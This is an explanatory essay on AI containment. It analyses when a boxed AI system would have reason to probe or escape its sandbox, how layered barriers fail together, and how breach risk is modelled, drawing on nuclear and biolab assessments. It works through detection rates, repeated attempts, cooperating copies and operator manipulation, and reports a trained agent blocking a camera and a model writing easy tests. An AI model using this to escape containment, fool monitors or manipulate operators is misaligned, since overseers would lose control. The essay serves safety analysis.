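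The dilemma works well for systems whose aims have nothing to do with the box. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes an example, in which a gate called the Airlock decides which of an AI agent's requests to carry out. The guarantee assumes that the agent can't affect the protected system in any other way, which developers usually achieve by running the agent in a sandbox. This assumption is about how developers set up the system and doesn't require the agent to cooperate. A hole in the sandbox would void the guarantee but wouldn't change what the agent wants.

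BoMAI always tries to get more reward in the current episode, and it ignores the outside world only because the box's walls prevent anything outside from providing any. Elsewhere in the *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* discussion, Cohen wrote that the agent lacks goals in the outside world "if and only if the box is secure".

In the journal version, Cohen and colleagues describe a variant of BoMAI whose score depends on how well the operator predicts events after reading its text. Inside the box, the agent can improve its score only by informing the operator. They say that without the box, the same agent with the same objective would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with something better at prediction.

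A hole that let influence out and back in would therefore defeat both safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that the wall and the lack of motive each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing. A developer who treats them as independent would multiply the two and get a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. But if a hole in the wall also creates the motive, that chance could be as high as 1 in 100. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one flaw defeats several layers.

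The safety theorem has the same weakness. It assumes that accurate models which supply a motive need more memory than μ, the perfectly accurate one. If outside events can change the reward during an episode, μ has to include them, so μ itself would normally be one of the models that supply a motive. The assumption would then fail, because μ can't need more memory than itself, and the theorem would no longer apply to the agent.

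### What a failed attempt costs

A hole in the box gives the agent a motive to interfere with its reward only if the attempt is worth the risk. Suppose, for example, that honest work earns the agent 0.9 out of a maximum reward of 1, and that an attempt to interfere succeeds with probability p and earns the full 1 if it does.

If a failed attempt forfeits the whole reward, the attempt is worth p on average. It pays only when p is greater than 0.9, so a 50% chance of success would not tempt the agent. If failure costs nothing, the agent still collects 0.9 when it fails, and the attempt is worth

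p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1p

This is more than 0.9 whenever p is above zero. A one-in-a-million chance would be enough, even though the wall is the same in both cases.

The room in the appendix penalises the agent for some containment failures. Disturbing the vacuum destroys the computer, and persuading the operator to leave early sets the remaining rewards to zero. But the agent can send a faint signal that nobody notices, get no response and carry on working. Besides reporting a breach, an alarm therefore makes attempts less attractive to the agent, but only those that would set it off.

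Another argument in the *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* discussion is that an operator who can be manipulated may make escape less likely. A powerful agent will take the easiest route to full reward, and if that route is manipulating the operator, it has no need to attack the wall. For example, an agent that could always talk the operator into giving it a reward of 1 would gain nothing by escaping. Making the operator harder to manipulate could therefore make the agent more likely to attack the wall.

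Cohen disagreed and said that the safety comes from the agent's lack of outside goals. That makes the argument depend again on whether the wall is secure. The safety valve might help if the wall is imperfect, but it works by letting the agent deceive the person who is supposed to judge its answers, which is a serious drawback. The argument's proponent acknowledged that the valve could also fail if the agent preferred a 99.99% chance of full reward to a 99.98% chance.

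### Would believing in the box be enough?

One participant in the discussion asked whether the box has to work, or whether it is enough for the agent to believe that it does. An agent plans using its beliefs, which may be wrong, so there are four cases, depending on whether the box works and whether the agent believes it does.

| | Agent believes the room is sealed | Agent believes influence can get out and back |
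|---|---|---|
| **Room is sealed** | No motive and no opportunity | Motive, but attempts fail |
| **Room leaks both ways** | Opportunity, but no motive | Motive and opportunity |

Developers who relied on belief alone would be in the bottom left cell, and might stay there for a long time. If nothing the agent does has an effect that returns through the hole, its data will never contradict the false belief, and the penalty on memory use favours models that leave the outside world out of the episode. But BoMAI also learns to predict the results of its own behaviour more and more accurately. If one of its messages had an outside effect that changed its reward, the agent would have evidence of the hole. Cohen and colleagues also note that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists without observing it directly. Such an agent may well suspect a hole.

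The top right cell shows why the critic's dilemma is too simple. Early on, BoMAI may wrongly believe that it can gain by influencing the outside world. That belief gives it an incentive to get out, so the wall has to work as an ordinary barrier. Later, if the theorem's assumptions hold, the agent probably loses this incentive because it learns that the wall is real. Developers therefore can't relax the wall in either period.

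### The operator walks out

The operator is a permitted channel, and a wide one, because a person who leaves the room can act on a conversation for years.

Cohen and colleagues' main reply to the risk of blackmail is that the operator can defeat a threat by doing nothing after leaving. They add that a threat of existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible one the agent could make.

The main reply, that the operator can do nothing, also depends on the wall. If influence could leave during an episode, the agent might set the damage in motion before making its threat, and doing nothing would no longer help. Even with a perfect wall, doing nothing means discarding any useful work from that episode. An operator who has spent hours getting a promising cancer treatment from the agent would find that hard, especially if the threat was vague about which action would trigger the harm.

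In the *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* discussion, Cohen proposed dividing the room in half and adding an observer to watch for manipulation. The observer's only power would be to end the episode if the operator seemed hypnotised or tried to communicate with the observer. If this failed, he thought the developers could change the arrangement and try again, because he did not expect one manipulated operator to be a catastrophe.

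His correspondent objected to the retrying because some forms of manipulation might be catastrophic, for example by spreading from person to person. Developers who block each form as they discover it, and keep going until they get a useful answer, give the agent more chances to find a catastrophic one than if they abandoned the design after the first failure. How much this matters depends on how common the catastrophic forms are. If each failure had an independent 1% chance of being catastrophic, to use another invented number, ten failures would carry a total risk of about 9.6%. Cohen thought catastrophe unlikely because the agent would have no reason to aim for it. That is a good reason to expect a low probability per failure, but it isn't enough to estimate that probability.

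### Cosmic rays

Even perfect walls and an incorruptible operator wouldn't make safety certain. Cohen argued this in a forum post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. The post's example, which is more favourable than BoMAI, is an agent that correctly learns what people value from what it observes. Since the agent could learn almost any set of values, some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, can flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is a tiny chance that they will flip exactly the bits needed to create that sequence. The probability that the agent stays safe for its entire lifetime is therefore less than 1.

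The argument doesn't rule out safety in the long run. Over time, the share of bits that cosmic rays flip should settle at a very low rate, and Cohen expected a competent learner to cope with that. He wasn't very worried about the unlucky case, writing that "insanely inconvenient cosmic ray activity is a risk I'm willing to take". He asked whether designers could aim for any guarantee stronger than eventual safety.

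Cosmic rays make certainty impossible, but the probability of failure can still be very low. If the fatal sequence required 100 particular bits to flip, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance, its probability would be 10^−900, which any safety case could ignore. A wiring fault in the exit mechanism could easily have a probability of one in a thousand. Either makes the probability of safety less than 1, so an argument based only on whether that probability equals 1 doesn't distinguish between them.

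Participants in the discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* suggested guarantees that would distinguish them. One was that, by a given time and with at least a given probability, the agent performs within a given distance of the best possible. Another participant described Delegative Reinforcement Learning, in which an agent hands control to an advisor when it isn't sure that an action is safe. Its guarantee limits the agent's total loss compared with an almost ideal policy, including losses in the early period that BoMAI's theorem doesn't cover. But the basic version assumes that the world has finitely many states and that the advisor never makes an irreversible mistake. It also assumes that the advisor never lets anything corrupt the channels that carry rewards and advice, which for a boxed agent is another assumption about the walls.

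## When would a contained system have a reason to test the boundary?

Cohen and colleagues have an argument about what BoMAI would gain by influencing the outside world. Developers have no such argument for most boxed systems, so they have to judge whether a system would probe the boundary, meaning act in ways that test whether influence can cross it. According to one well-known line of reasoning, almost any goal would give a system a reason to do so.

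Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that advanced AI systems of any design would protect themselves and acquire resources, and called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot resists being turned off, because then it would play no more chess, and it breaks into other machines to copy itself and get more resources. Omohundro also argued that an intelligent program would treat operating system barriers to modifying itself as "problems to solve" if the modification served its goals.

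Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave this idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's candidates include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Applied to a box, the argument runs as follows:

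1. The system has a final goal and chooses the actions that it expects to further that goal.
2. Whatever the goal is, more computing power, more resources and better protection against shutdown would probably further it.
3. The system can get more of these things outside the box than inside.
4. Getting out would therefore probably further its goal.
5. A system capable enough to see this will therefore probably try to get out.

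Giving a system a modest goal may not remove its reason to test the boundary. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use extra resources to check and recheck that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent would keep going as long as it had nothing better to do. Similarly, a boxed system that has finished a mathematical proof might want more computers to recheck it.

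### From useful to worth pursuing

Critics mostly attack the step from 4 to 5. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help with many of a person's ends, yet most people don't try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Whether an agent should pursue something depends on these factors as well as on how useful it would be. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first.

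Gallow then tests the thesis mathematically by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random. If the agent makes a single decision between two options, and can care about every difference between them, it is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, or a series of decisions, some biases appear. The agent leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow concludes that the thesis has "grains of truth" but is mostly false.

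These biases conflict when a contained system could try to escape, because success would open up many later choices but the attempt leaves a lot to chance. A bias towards later choices can also favour risk. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires will usually play, because playing leads to more choices. A system like that might be willing to risk shutdown.

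Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would be useful to many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful to Thorstad, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who argues that AI power-seeking would lead to catastrophe has to show that an AI system would lack any comparable restraint.

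Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, shutdown is a single state that an agent can never leave, while staying on lets it reach many others. Most ways of shuffling the agent's rewards among the states make staying on the better plan. A similar count seems to favour leaving a box, since there are more states outside than inside.

Thorstad replies by imagining that we add Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem favours going there. If agents really would go, developers have an easy fix. If they wouldn't, because they would see that the states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. More generally, training doesn't shuffle rewards at random. There are many ways to harm an old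 lady crossing the street, but their number doesn't make a decent person more likely to choose one.

This is a good objection to any argument that goes straight from counting to a prediction. Thorstad's evidence that training would instil restraint is weaker. The language model GPT-4o was asked to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. The refusal shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but it is little evidence about whether an agent in the middle of a long task would do something much less monstrous, such as leaving a sandbox to fetch a missing file.

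In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) answers Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If a new position extends that range in every direction, an agent with almost any goal will accept a small enough risk of failure to reach it. This result doesn't depend on counting states.

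However, real choices rarely give an agent more options of every kind, because doing one thing usually rules out another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. For example, an agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants the power to prevent a few bad ones, while an agent that is unhappy with most outcomes wants the power to bring about a few good ones. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance at nearly absolute power. Even then, the agent may not seek power if it already expects to do very well or would have to give up a lot to get it.

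Other critics attack different premises. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines two leading accounts of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and finds that neither supports the dangerous version of the instrumental convergence thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. If so, a boxed system has one less reason to escape, because it would not necessarily be trying to avoid retraining.

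The participants disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems will have anything like random goals, and Gallow and Thorstad don't claim to have shown that power-seeking is unlikely. Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. A system in a well-built box is in that position, so developers can't predict what it would do from the general thesis and have to look at the particular system, task and box.

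### Which variables are worth influencing?

Causal diagrams like the one Cohen and colleagues drew for BoMAI offer a more precise tool. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used such diagrams to work out which variables an agent could have an incentive to control. They counted any variable that the agent would benefit from if it could set it at will. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that this definition overstates the incentives, because it includes events that the agent cannot feasibly bring about.

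*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) addresses this question with the idea of an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a variable if it can affect how well it meets its objective by influencing that variable.

One example is a system that recommends posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and the opinions. To test whether the system has an incentive to control those opinions, we keep the posts it would actually choose but give the user the opinions that some other posts would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the system's choice affects clicks partly through the user's opinions, so the system has an incentive to control them. It has this incentive even though its designers may have wanted only posts that suit the user.

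An agent has an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows on the diagram runs from the agent's decision to the variable and on to the agent's objective. In the simplest example in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), an action affects a variable Z, but Z does not affect the reward, so the agent has no incentive to control Z.

A developer can therefore remove an agent's incentive to influence the outside world in either of two ways. Walls stop the agent's actions from affecting anything outside, while rules about the task and its scoring stop anything outside from affecting the objective. If the wall might have a hole, the link from the outside world to the objective matters more, and that link differs greatly between three cases.

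In the first case, the system can complete its task entirely inside the box. Suppose it has one hour and a fixed amount of computing power to prove a theorem, and a program in the same box checks the proof. Nothing outside can change the result within the hour, so a system that cares only about that result has no incentive to influence anything outside. Without the limits on time and computing power, the system could do better by borrowing another machine, as the paperclip maker could.

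In the second case, something outside the sandbox would help with the task. For example, a system might have to repair a program that depends on a software package missing from the sandbox. Fetching the package would raise its score, so it has a control incentive over something outside, even though it is pursuing the harmless goal its developers intended. This incentive doesn't depend on any general thesis about power, and it disappears if the developers supply the package or the system finishes the task.

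In the third case, the system values some outside outcome for its own sake, such as the success of a political cause. It has a reason to test the boundary even when it has everything it needs for its task, and even after the task ends, because the task isn't its goal. It may also have less need to cross the boundary by a forbidden route, since it can try to influence the person who reads its answers.

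### When an attempt pays

A control incentive shows that the system could gain something, but not how much it would risk to get it. Let p be the chance of success, as the system estimates it. Let the gain be how much better success would be than carrying on as before, and the loss how much worse failure would be, both measured by the system's own objective. An attempt is worth making when

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

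or, rearranged, when p is greater than loss / (gain + loss). In the earlier example, where success would raise a reward of 0.9 to 1 and failure would forfeit it, the agent stood to gain 10 points out of 100 or lose 90, hence the 90% threshold. If the figures are the other way round, 10% is enough.

This condition is consistent with both sides of the earlier debate. Tarsney's result about power concerns the gain, which is positive for almost any agent if getting out extends its range in every direction. Gallow's objection concerns the rest of the formula. The safety-valve argument about BoMAI also fits, because making a system better off inside reduces the gain and increases the loss.

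The average loss from a failed attempt depends on how often operators catch one. Suppose success would gain the system 10 points, a failure that operators caught would lose it 200, and an unnoticed failure would lose it nothing. If operators catch half of failed attempts, the average loss is 100 points, and the system needs about a 91% chance of success for an attempt to break even. If they catch only 1%, the average loss is 2 points, and it needs about 17%. Detection can also reduce the gain, if operators notice a successful breach soon enough to undo its effects.

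A penalty deters a system only if the system wants to avoid it. As Gallow says, "A cost is something you don't want," so assumptions about costs are assumptions about what the system wants. Shutdown is a serious loss to a system halfway through a task it cares about, but it may be almost no loss if the task is finished or the operators were about to replace the system anyway.

A system can have reason to probe the boundary even when it has no reason to attempt a full escape. The system described earlier would gain 10 points by getting out and lose 90 by failing. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that the wall has a hole, and that an attempt is certain to succeed if the hole exists and certain to fail otherwise. If it made the attempt at once, it would lose 85 points on average. But if it could first find out whether the hole exists without losing any points, it would make the attempt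 only if the hole was there, and would gain half a point on average.

This is an instance of a general result in decision theory, which Bostrom and Tarsney both discuss, that free information never makes a rational agent worse off under idealised assumptions. A safety argument therefore shouldn't assume that a system has no reason to look for an escape just because it would never risk one. An alarm that responds to probing can remove the reason to probe. If each probe carried even a 1% chance of the 90-point loss, the expected loss would be 0.9 points, more than the expected gain from the information.

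### Many tries, many copies and fake surroundings

Repeated attempts raise a system's chance of success if failures go unnoticed. A system with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. If the operators have a 1% chance of catching each failure, and stop the system when they do, its chance of succeeding before they catch it is only about 9%. Both figures assume that the tries are independent. Repeating a method that can't breach the boundary doesn't help, so a system would need to vary its methods to benefit from persistence.

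Copies can have a similar effect, depending on what they want. If each copy cares only about its own reward, it gains nothing from another copy's success. But suppose 1,000 copies all want the same outcome in the outside world, and the operators shut down only the copy they catch. One copy's success would help them all, while its failure would remove only a thousandth of their combined effort. If this reduces the loss from 90 points to 0.09 and the gain stays at 10, the chance of success needed to make an attempt worthwhile falls from 90% to about 0.9%. Bostrom similarly notes that a software agent that can duplicate itself may care little about preserving any particular copy, as long as something with its goals continues. Operators could reverse much of this effect by pausing every copy whenever they caught one.

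A system might also believe that its surroundings are simulated. Bostrom notes that this could give an advanced agent various instrumental reasons for action, depending on what kind of simulation it thought it was in. The belief would tend to deter a system that wants real outcomes from testing the boundary, because it has less to gain from a fake outside world and may expect someone to be watching. If it cared only about real effects and was 90% sure that the outside was fake, its expected gain would fall by 90%.

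But the same belief could make a system that only wants to finish its task more reckless. Such a system may ordinarily treat damage to other people's machines as a reason not to attempt to cross the boundary. If it thinks the machines are part of a simulation, it loses that reason, but getting the missing package would still raise its score. It could then do real damage if it is wrong about the simulation. Telling a system that it is in a simulation could therefore make one kind of system safer and another more dangerous.

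All these calculations use the system's own beliefs. An overconfident system would make attempts that fail, and the operators could learn from those they noticed. A trained model also might not weigh gains and losses consistently. The condition is most useful for identifying which changes should make probing more or less likely, and much less useful for producing a number for a safety case.

### Training for a short horizon

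BoMAI is myopic because its designers wrote that into the algorithm. Developers of practical systems have to train them to have a short horizon, and *MONA* is the most direct attempt to do so.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. If a harmless-looking first step makes a cheat possible at the second step, training strengthens both. MONA prevents this by training each step only on its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so what actually happens later doesn't reinforce earlier steps.

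The experiments compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings where a cheat takes more than one step. In the first, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and it earns reward when the program passes. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. In the second, the cheat is to pass hidden information from one step to the next. In the third, a simple agent on a grid earns reward for pushing boxes into a hole while a camera watches, and is supposed to stop after one. Ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera and pushed in more. MONA avoided the multi-step cheats without requiring the overseer to be able to recognise them.

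Of the three experiments, the camera one is closest to a box, because blocking a camera is a way of defeating a monitor. It suggests that developers can avoid reinforcing a long escape plan whose first steps look pointless to an overseer. The method does less to prevent a breach that takes one step and is rewarded immediately, such as fetching the missing package. *MONA* presents this as a deliberate tradeoff that reduces multi-step cheating but leaves overseers to deal with single-step cheating by other means. The system also loses ability wherever the overseer fails to see that an unusual step is a good one. The experiments used small settings in which the researchers knew in advance which cheat to look for.

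Even perfect training of this kind would control only which behaviour earns reward, so the system might still care about something beyond the episode. That would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but produces unintended behaviour in new situations. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a setting with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. During training, the goals of collecting keys and opening chests had led to much the same behaviour.

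The same thing could happen with time. Developers might train three systems in one-hour episodes. The first system's goal is a high score in the current hour. The second's is the success of the user's project, however long it takes. The third's is some outcome in the outside world, and it predicts that scoring well will lead its developers to deploy it. If all three work equally hard for the score, they behave identically, and training doesn't favour the first. Their behaviour differs only when an action can affect something after the hour ends.

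There are two reasons to doubt that the first would be the usual result. Language models learn from human writing before this kind of training begins, and people often plan beyond the next hour. Customers also want agents that can complete projects over several days, so developers have a commercial reason to reward concern for later results.

Thorstad expects misgeneralisation to become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of situations, and notes that many of the known examples come from very simple systems. Any current language model can explain why collecting keys is a mistake. This is a fair reason to doubt that training would produce a wildly alien goal. It is less reassuring about time horizons, because the second system's goal doesn't come from a misunderstanding. It is the goal a conscientious employee would have, and for that reason it might extend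 to what happens after the door opens.

Such a system would be much less dangerous than the third, since it would presumably also care about the user's wishes, including the wish that it stay in its box. But the sealed-room argument would no longer apply to either system. Developers could try to tell the three apart by offering a choice between a higher score now and a better result next week. The second system would probably choose the better result, but the third might recognise the test and take the higher score.

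## How is the chance of a breach modelled?

The simplest models of a breach leave out the contained system's goals. They treat the box's failures like those of a pump or a light bulb, as occasional events with causes unrelated to anything the system does. This describes the risk poorly if a capable system is searching the box for holes. But boxes also fail because of bad wiring and forgotten settings, and the models work reasonably well for those failures.

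### Many runs

Suppose a boxed system has the same small chance p of a breach on every run, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance of one safe run is 1 − p, and the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. So

P(at least one breach in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a breach is about 1% over 100 runs, 9.5% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. A company that completes 10,000 runs a day would probably have a breach on the first day. To keep the chance over 10,000 runs to 1%, p would have to be about 1 in a million.

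Runs often aren't independent. One box might have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach on each run. Another might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of having been wired wrongly, in which case it leaks on every run. Any single run is equally risky in either box, and the expected number of breaches over 10,000 runs is one for both. But the chance of at least one breach over those runs is 63% for the first box and 0.01% for the second. A single test that could detect a leak would reveal the bad wiring, whereas the first box could easily pass a thousand such tests.

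Runs can also differ in risk. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 runs are routine, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a breach, and the other 100 are hacking exercises, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance. The chance of at least one breach is 64%, almost the same as before, but the hacking exercises account for 99% of the expected breaches. People deciding which runs to watch couldn't see this from an average rate.

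### Adding layers

Developers can put one barrier inside another, so that a breach requires both to fail. Suppose a software sandbox and a network filter each fail on 1 run in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 run in 10,000.

The layers may have more in common than their designer thinks. The same administrator may have set up both using the same mistaken instructions, or both may depend on one faulty piece of software. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists shared manufacturers, environments and maintenance among the usual sources of such common-cause failures.

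Engineers can work out the effect with a fault tree. They write the unwanted outcome at the top, here "influence gets past both layers", and work down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. This tree has two branches, one where a shared cause defeats both layers and one where the sandbox and the filter happen to fail separately on the same run.

Suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from the shared cause. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, and each layer has a 0.009 chance of failing by itself. The total is

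0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108

or about 1 in 925. That is nearly eleven times worse than the independent figure, and more than 90% of it comes from the shared cause.

| Layers, each failing on 1 run in 100 | Breach chance per run | Over 1,000 runs | Over 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, independent | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| Two, with a tenth of failures shared | 1 in 925 | 66% | over 99.9% |
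| Three, with the same tenth shared by all | 1 in 999 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Two with a tenth shared, plus an unrelated third | 1 in 92,500 | 1.1% | 10% |

Adding a third layer with the same weakness barely reduces the risk, while adding an unrelated one cuts it a hundredfold. This difference supports Babcock and colleagues' advice to combine dissimilar mechanisms.

The tenth is an invented figure, and the answer depends heavily on it, so developers would need evidence of the real share.

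An event tree works in the opposite direction, from an initial mishap to its possible results. Suppose a technician leaves a wireless card switched on in the isolated machine in the locked room after 1 update in 50. The next two nodes are a check before start-up, which misses the card 1 time in 10, and the room's shielding, which fails to block the signal 1 time in 20. Multiplying the probabilities along this path gives 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 breach in 10,000 updates.

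Each figure after the first must be the chance of failure given everything earlier on the path. If the technician who left the card on also does the check, believing it is off, the check might miss the mistake half the time. The answer is then 1 in 2,000, although the room and its equipment are the same. Reactor analysts use both kinds of tree. According to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, they multiply the failure probabilities of single pumps, valves and power sources to find how often a combination of failures would damage the core and release radiation.

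### The reactor building

A nuclear plant has a real box, the containment building around the reactor. Engineers describe its reliability with the conditional containment failure probability, the chance that the building fails once an accident has damaged the reactor core. They multiply this by the frequency of core damage to get the frequency of a radioactive release. In an invented example, if core damage occurred once in 100,000 years of operation and the building failed in 1 out of 10 such accidents, a release would occur about once in a million years.

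The figure is conditional because the accident the building must contain may also weaken it. Some plants have an ice condenser containment, in which a large store of ice absorbs steam and igniters burn off hydrogen before it can build up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inspection Manual* puts the conditional chance of an early containment failure below 0.1 if the igniters are available. But the igniters need electricity, so this estimate doesn't apply when a loss of power at the site leads to the core damage.

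That 0.1 is an estimate for one design, not a limit that every plant must meet. US regulations state their overall expectation in words, as an "extremely low probability" of accidents that could release radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation for New Reactors* (2015), a guide for the agency's reviewers, treats the containment boundary as the last barrier in a severe accident. Applicants must show that it can withstand the pressure and temperature of the more likely severe accidents. Reviewers must confirm that the risk assessment covers every common-cause failure in the plant's digital controls.

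Engineers can calculate the pressure an accident would create and the pressure at which a containment structure would give way. The strength of an AI box would have to be expressed as something like the amount of skilled effort it can withstand, which has no agreed unit.

The reactor calculation also depends on core damage being rare. A containment building that failed in 1 accident out of 10 would be a poor sole defence, but it is useful when accidents are rare. Developers who have no reassuring evidence about an AI system's aims have no small number to use in place of core damage frequency, so the box has to provide all the safety.

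Even nuclear engineers left out some causes of failure at first. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), an early US study of reactor risk, estimated how often a containment would fail to seal. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Task II.E.4 Containment Design*, the estimate did not include undetected openings, so analysts later adjusted the accident frequencies to add them. The Commission has also acknowledged that engineers of that period were less aware of dependencies between systems and of failures that affect several parts in the same way.

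The size of the first omission depends on how often someone checks. Suppose a worker leaves a valve open once every ten years. With monthly checks, it stays open for half a month on average, so the building is open about 0.4% of the time. With yearly checks, it stays open for half a year on average, or 5% of the time. The workers are equally careful in both cases, but with yearly checks the building is twelve times as likely to be open when an accident happens. The same calculation applies to a misconfigured AI box that its operators believe is closed.

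### Two estimates for one laboratory

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens also depend on containment. The US Department of Homeland Security planned the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, to study foot-and-mouth disease and other threats to livestock. Congress blocked construction money until the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, had reviewed the department's risk assessment. The Council found the assessment inadequate, Congress ordered a revision, and the Council reviewed that too.

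The 2010 assessment described the laboratory as bringing "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of the virus arriving from elsewhere. It didn't calculate that other risk or combine its own estimates over the laboratory's life. The National Academies' *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* showed that the department's estimates implied a nearly 70% chance over 50 years that the virus would escape and cause an infection outside, with an economic impact of $9 billion to $50 billion. The same risk sounds much less alarming as an annual figure, which would be about 2.4% if the risk were the same every year.

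The reviewers did not endorse the 70% figure. They thought the real risk could well be higher, partly because the department had overlooked the daily washing of large animal pens, which would throw virus into the air and put an unusually heavy load on the filters.

The revised assessment, published in 2012, used event trees (which it mislabelled fault trees) to cover 142 events that could lead to a release. It put the total chance of a release at about 0.11% over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 a year. The 2010 figure was for infections outside the laboratory, whereas the 2012 figure included releases that would infect nothing. An infection requires a release, so the gap between the two assessments is at least as large as the gap between their figures.

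Part of the drop may be due to better plans, since the building's design was further along by then. But the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) found that questionable assumptions had also made the estimate artificially low. The assessment treated all events as independent and assumed, with little justification, that workers in at least one pathway would make errors several times less often than similarly skilled workers elsewhere.

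Some of the inputs were wrong. The assessment used a failure rate of 2.5% for respirator masks and cited a published study. The National Research Council pointed out that this study, of workers after Hurricane Katrina, had found a failure rate of around 75%. For certain laboratory procedures, the assessment assumed a virus concentration at least 100 times too low for the most common kind of work. It also treated equipment as either fully working or completely failed, which left out a steriliser or filter that is slightly faulty but hasn't set off an alarm.

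Errors like these multiply, so if three factors are each ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low, even though an expert might find each factor only a little optimistic. The National Research Council gave this warning about the 2012 estimate and noted that the assessment had described its optimistic values as conservative.

The reviewers thought the 2012 assessment overstated the risk from natural hazards, partly because it ignored how strong the building would be. The assessment found that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely than ordinary operations to cause a release. Combined with its total risk, this ratio implies that all the mistakes and breakdowns of everyday operation would release the virus only about once in a million years, which would be hard to believe for almost any workplace. The reviewers noted that a laboratory escape had already caused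 an outbreak in the UK in 2007.

Overestimating one risk doesn't make up for underestimating another, even if the total is right. An official who trusted the 2012 ranking would spend money on earthquake protection that would be better spent on training.

The evidence on respirators also casts doubt on the 2010 figure. About half of the 70% came from workers carrying the virus out in their airways because they wore no respirators. But laboratories elsewhere handled the virus without them, and experiments with a couple of strains suggested that showering and changing clothes were enough to stop workers spreading it between animal rooms. The true figure could therefore be well below 70% and still far above 0.11%. So few laboratories were comparable that neither estimate could be checked against much experience.

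The Council judged the 2012 assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects", but stressed that it was not criticising the building's design, which appeared sound. An AI developer could likewise build good containment and still have no defensible estimate of the chance of a breach.

### Something that looks for the hole

Both Kansas assessments excluded terrorism and other malicious acts. That made the modelling much easier, because a storm does not pick the weakest wall.

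Suppose a box has ten routes that might let influence out. Nine fail 1 time in 1,000 when something tests them, and the tenth fails 1 time in 10. A random fault, equally likely to test any of them, gets through about 1.1% of the time. An adversary that knows the box's weakest route picks the tenth and gets through 10% of the time. Making the other nine routes perfect would leave the adversary's chance at 10%, while making the tenth as reliable as the others would reduce it to 0.1%.

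An adversary also learns from failure. Suppose exactly one of the ten routes is open, and a system doesn't know which. It would have a 65% chance of finding the opening within ten tries if it picked at random each time, but it would be certain to find it if it crossed off each route that failed. The formula for repeated runs underestimates the risk here because each failure makes the next try more likely to succeed.

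Modelling a breach as a random failure is reasonable only when nothing selects for actions that get out. Such selection doesn't require malice. A system that is only trying to install a missing software package may try a second route when the first is closed. Training can also select for breaches, since crossing the boundary by accident may raise the reward and so make the same behaviour more likely next time.

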